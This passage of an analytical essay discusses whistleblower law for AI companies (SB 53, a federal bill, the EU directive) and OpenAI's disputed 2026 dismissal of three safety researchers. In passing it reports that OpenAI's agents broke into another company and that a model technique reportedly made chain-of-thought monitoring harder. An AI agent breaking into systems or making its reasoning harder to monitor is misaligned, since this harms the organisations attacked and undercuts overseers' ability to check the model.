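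For boards, the best feature of SB 53 is its rule on handling safety concerns. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must let safety staff report concerns anonymously, update them monthly on the investigation, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. A chief executive therefore cannot lawfully keep such a report from the board permanently. But if a launch is two weeks away, the report may not reach directors until after the launch, and they do not have to decide anything once they have read it.

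Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This matters because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even one below California's threshold. Sayidali and colleagues use the example of the Hugging Face break-in, where it is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who foresaw it and warned a government body. Under the bill, the employee would complain first to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act, according to congress.wiki. No contract could waive these rights, so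 a company could not use exit agreements like OpenAI's to get round them.

The bill also has gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, argue that it might not cover evaluators a company hires to test its models, or employees who report breaches of state AI law. They campaign for stronger protection, but their criticism of the drafting may still be correct.

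Congress has not passed Grassley's bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day he introduced it. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which is much more likely to pass because Congress passes one every year. There is no sign yet that the amendment has become law. A broader House draft has its own whistleblower rules, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Whistleblowers could lose protection if the draft replaced SB 53's employment rules with weaker ones.

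The EU's whistleblowing directive covers the widest group of people and imposes the clearest duty to reply. A company with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The directive protects only reports of breaches, but the AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. People who go public also keep their protection if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. These rules probably do little for an engineer employed in San Francisco. They probably do little for Google DeepMind's staff in London either, because Britain has left the EU, but a 1998 British law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety.

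None of these laws clearly protects an American employee who talks to an independent testing organisation. AI companies increasingly promise to bring such organisations inside the company, where staff have to work with them.

### Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger

Jacob Coxon bypassed these channels when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Congress noticed. Within days, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator John Kennedy was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. But senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch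 bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other events and warnings also contributed to the alarm. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, and the heads of several AI companies were themselves saying that progress was too fast.

Evan Hubinger publicly gave a similar warning but kept his job testing Anthropic's safety methods, presumably because he believes he can reduce the danger more from inside the company.

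Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable AI companies, which made people take him seriously, but he can no longer see how Anthropic's next model behaves in testing. Hubinger stayed, so he can see this and could take it to the directors, but he has to accept that people will ask why he helps to build something he thinks might kill them.

Neither man publicly gave Anthropic's directors a finding to investigate. Their warnings were about the whole industry, and one company's board cannot stop a race between companies. The warnings were better suited to legislators, who can bind every company at once.

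Anthropic deserves some credit for tolerating an alarming statement from Hubinger, a senior employee. But he was giving his opinion about the future, which did not require him to reveal anything secret. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later had been handling its confidential information every day, so the two cases do not show that Anthropic tolerates dissent better than OpenAI does.

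### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

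Korbak and Balesni also studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. On 1 September, evidently after someone had talked to the press, The Information published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made such monitoring harder.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a fuller statement on 9 October, it said a "thorough investigation" had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).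 It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not describe what any of the three had done.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their own account the day before in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the Mission Advisory Council, and the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. They denied being the source for The Information and wrote that the article had hurt their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to models that nobody can monitor. Each then gave a separate explanation.

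Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The reason he was given, though not in writing, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its rules while it was under way, and Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time.

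Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to access it for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

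Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

They also mentioned a rumour among staff that they had shared a memo written for the board. They wrote that they could not respond to it because nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

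The letter ends with three requests. It asks OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and not to use the dismissals as a reason to drop METR. It also asks the company not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor, and quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had said publicly that the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Finally, it asks OpenAI to say publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside groups.

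### How far each account holds up

The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say some were still being developed during the investigation. Both could be partly right, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing confidential documents but no settled rule about what its liaison may tell an outside investigator.

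OpenAI's best argument is that the three had access to very sensitive material and that a company must be able to act when it finds a breach. Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email. OpenAI also had reasons not to publish its evidence, since doing so might identify other employees, reveal the confidential material or lead to a defamation suit. It is hard to argue that the company was punishing safety concerns in general, because in the same week it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers reported bad test results.

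The strongest point in the researchers' favor is that they gave details people inside OpenAI can check. Some directors must know whether Balesni was really working with them, the IT department should have a record of Wang's request, and METR knows what Korbak told it. People who expect to be proved wrong seldom give so many checkable details. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account as a whole, but its published statements did not contradict any of these details.

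Outsiders cannot tell from this which side is right. If the IT records support Wang, dismissing her over that email looks harsh, and it would matter what else OpenAI had against her. If Korbak gave METR material that the agreed investigation did not cover, OpenAI's decision would be easier to defend. A leak inquiry after The Information's article could explain why three people accused of such different faults lost their jobs in the same week, since it would naturally look at everyone who worked on monitoring. That is a guess, but it would fit both accounts.

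WilmerHale had criticised OpenAI's old board for dismissing Altman without a full inquiry or a chance to respond. The company says its investigation this time was thorough. If it counted the allegation about the memo against the three without putting it to them, it repeated the old board's mistake of not allowing a response.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts, and that the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about its weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said she had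 discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

Wang wrote that the three of them "were not the first" to leave in suspicious circumstances. The pattern is worrying, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because safety staff raise concerns as part of their job. Nearly anyone OpenAI dismisses from a safety team, for whatever reason, will have raised one recently.

### What has happened since

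None of the three bodies is known to have answered the letter publicly. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI staff and advises management, so it was never likely to contradict the company. The Safety and Security Committee is better placed. Its formal powers concern safety decisions, and it may regard dismissals as a matter for managers. But it depends on safety staff for its knowledge of OpenAI's models, so it has good reason to find out whether those staff are now afraid to speak. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could ask the committee's members about this at one of their regular meetings.

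None of the three is publicly known to have sued either. SB 53 would be an awkward basis for a lawsuit. Korbak and Balesni would probably count as covered employees, but the law does not list METR or researchers at rival companies as recipients of protected reports. They would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them partly for telling a superior, a colleague who could act on the information, or a public authority about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Balesni's discussions with board members might come closest. Wang could argue that OpenAI used the email as a pretext, but she would first need evidence of a protected report.

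Wang called on her former colleagues to "take a stand now". Forlini reported that controversy continued among staff and that the company replied with an internal memo, but no public petition like the one of November 2023 has followed. The letter borrows the slogan staff used then, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". In 2023 employees had the company's most popular leader on their side, a rival employer had offered all of them jobs, and a share sale was at stake. This time the leaders had made the decision. According to the three researchers, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so many staff were worried about the technology. The lack of a public protest could mean that employees believed OpenAI's account, were protesting privately, or were frightened. A board that wanted to know which would have to survey them anonymously.

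### Confidentiality and fear

AI companies have some secrets that outsiders should want them to keep. Thieves could use details of how a company protects its model weights. A full account of a break-in may describe flaws that other attackers could exploit, and a published test for biological weapons knowledge may reveal some of that knowledge. If safety staff could share such material freely whenever they felt worried, managers would soon stop showing it to them, and fewer people in the company would be able to notice a danger.

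Much of what a company marks confidential is merely embarrassing or commercially useful, not dangerous. Rivals may gain a little from learning that a model failed a safety test or that managers overruled the people who ran it, but criminals gain almost nothing. Rules on sensitive information should treat such material differently from information that would help criminals, and they should allow more disclosure to an investigator the company has hired than to a journalist.

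Dismissals also affect colleagues who have done nothing wrong, because they cannot see the evidence and have to guess what would get them dismissed too. In the example of the tester, directors who hear nothing from her can lower their estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw from 10% to about 4%, because she would probably have spoken if she had found one. If the dismissal of some colleagues meant she would report a flaw only 10% of the time, her silence should lower the estimate only to about 9%. The directors would have lost nearly all the reassurance they used to get from a quiet testing team, and they may not realise it.

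The effect is much the same whether or not the dismissals were justified. A company that dismissed safety staff for good reasons therefore has a particular interest in proving it, and can do so without publishing secrets. OpenAI's committee could hire an outside lawyer to read the evidence, hear the three researchers, and publish a page stating whether the rules were clear at the time, whether the three broke them, and whether OpenAI had treated other staff the same way. If the findings went against the company, it could offer the researchers their jobs back.

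A company could promise to give safety staff written reasons before dismissing them and to have an independent director review the file within two weeks. It could suspend their access to sensitive systems at once, so the delay would not put those systems at risk. Some employees would abuse the arrangement by filing a safety report when they saw a dismissal coming. That is tolerable if the director can only review the decision and report it to the rest of the board, because an employee with a weak case would gain no more than two weeks' pay.

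Clear rules made in advance would help more than any review afterwards. Before an outside evaluator arrives, the company could list the systems and documents the evaluator may see, name someone who can approve exceptions within a day, and log what staff share. Under such rules, Korbak's dispute with OpenAI would have been about whether an entry was in the log. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give evaluators permanent access, so many more employees will soon talk to outsiders about their employer's failures as part of their jobs.
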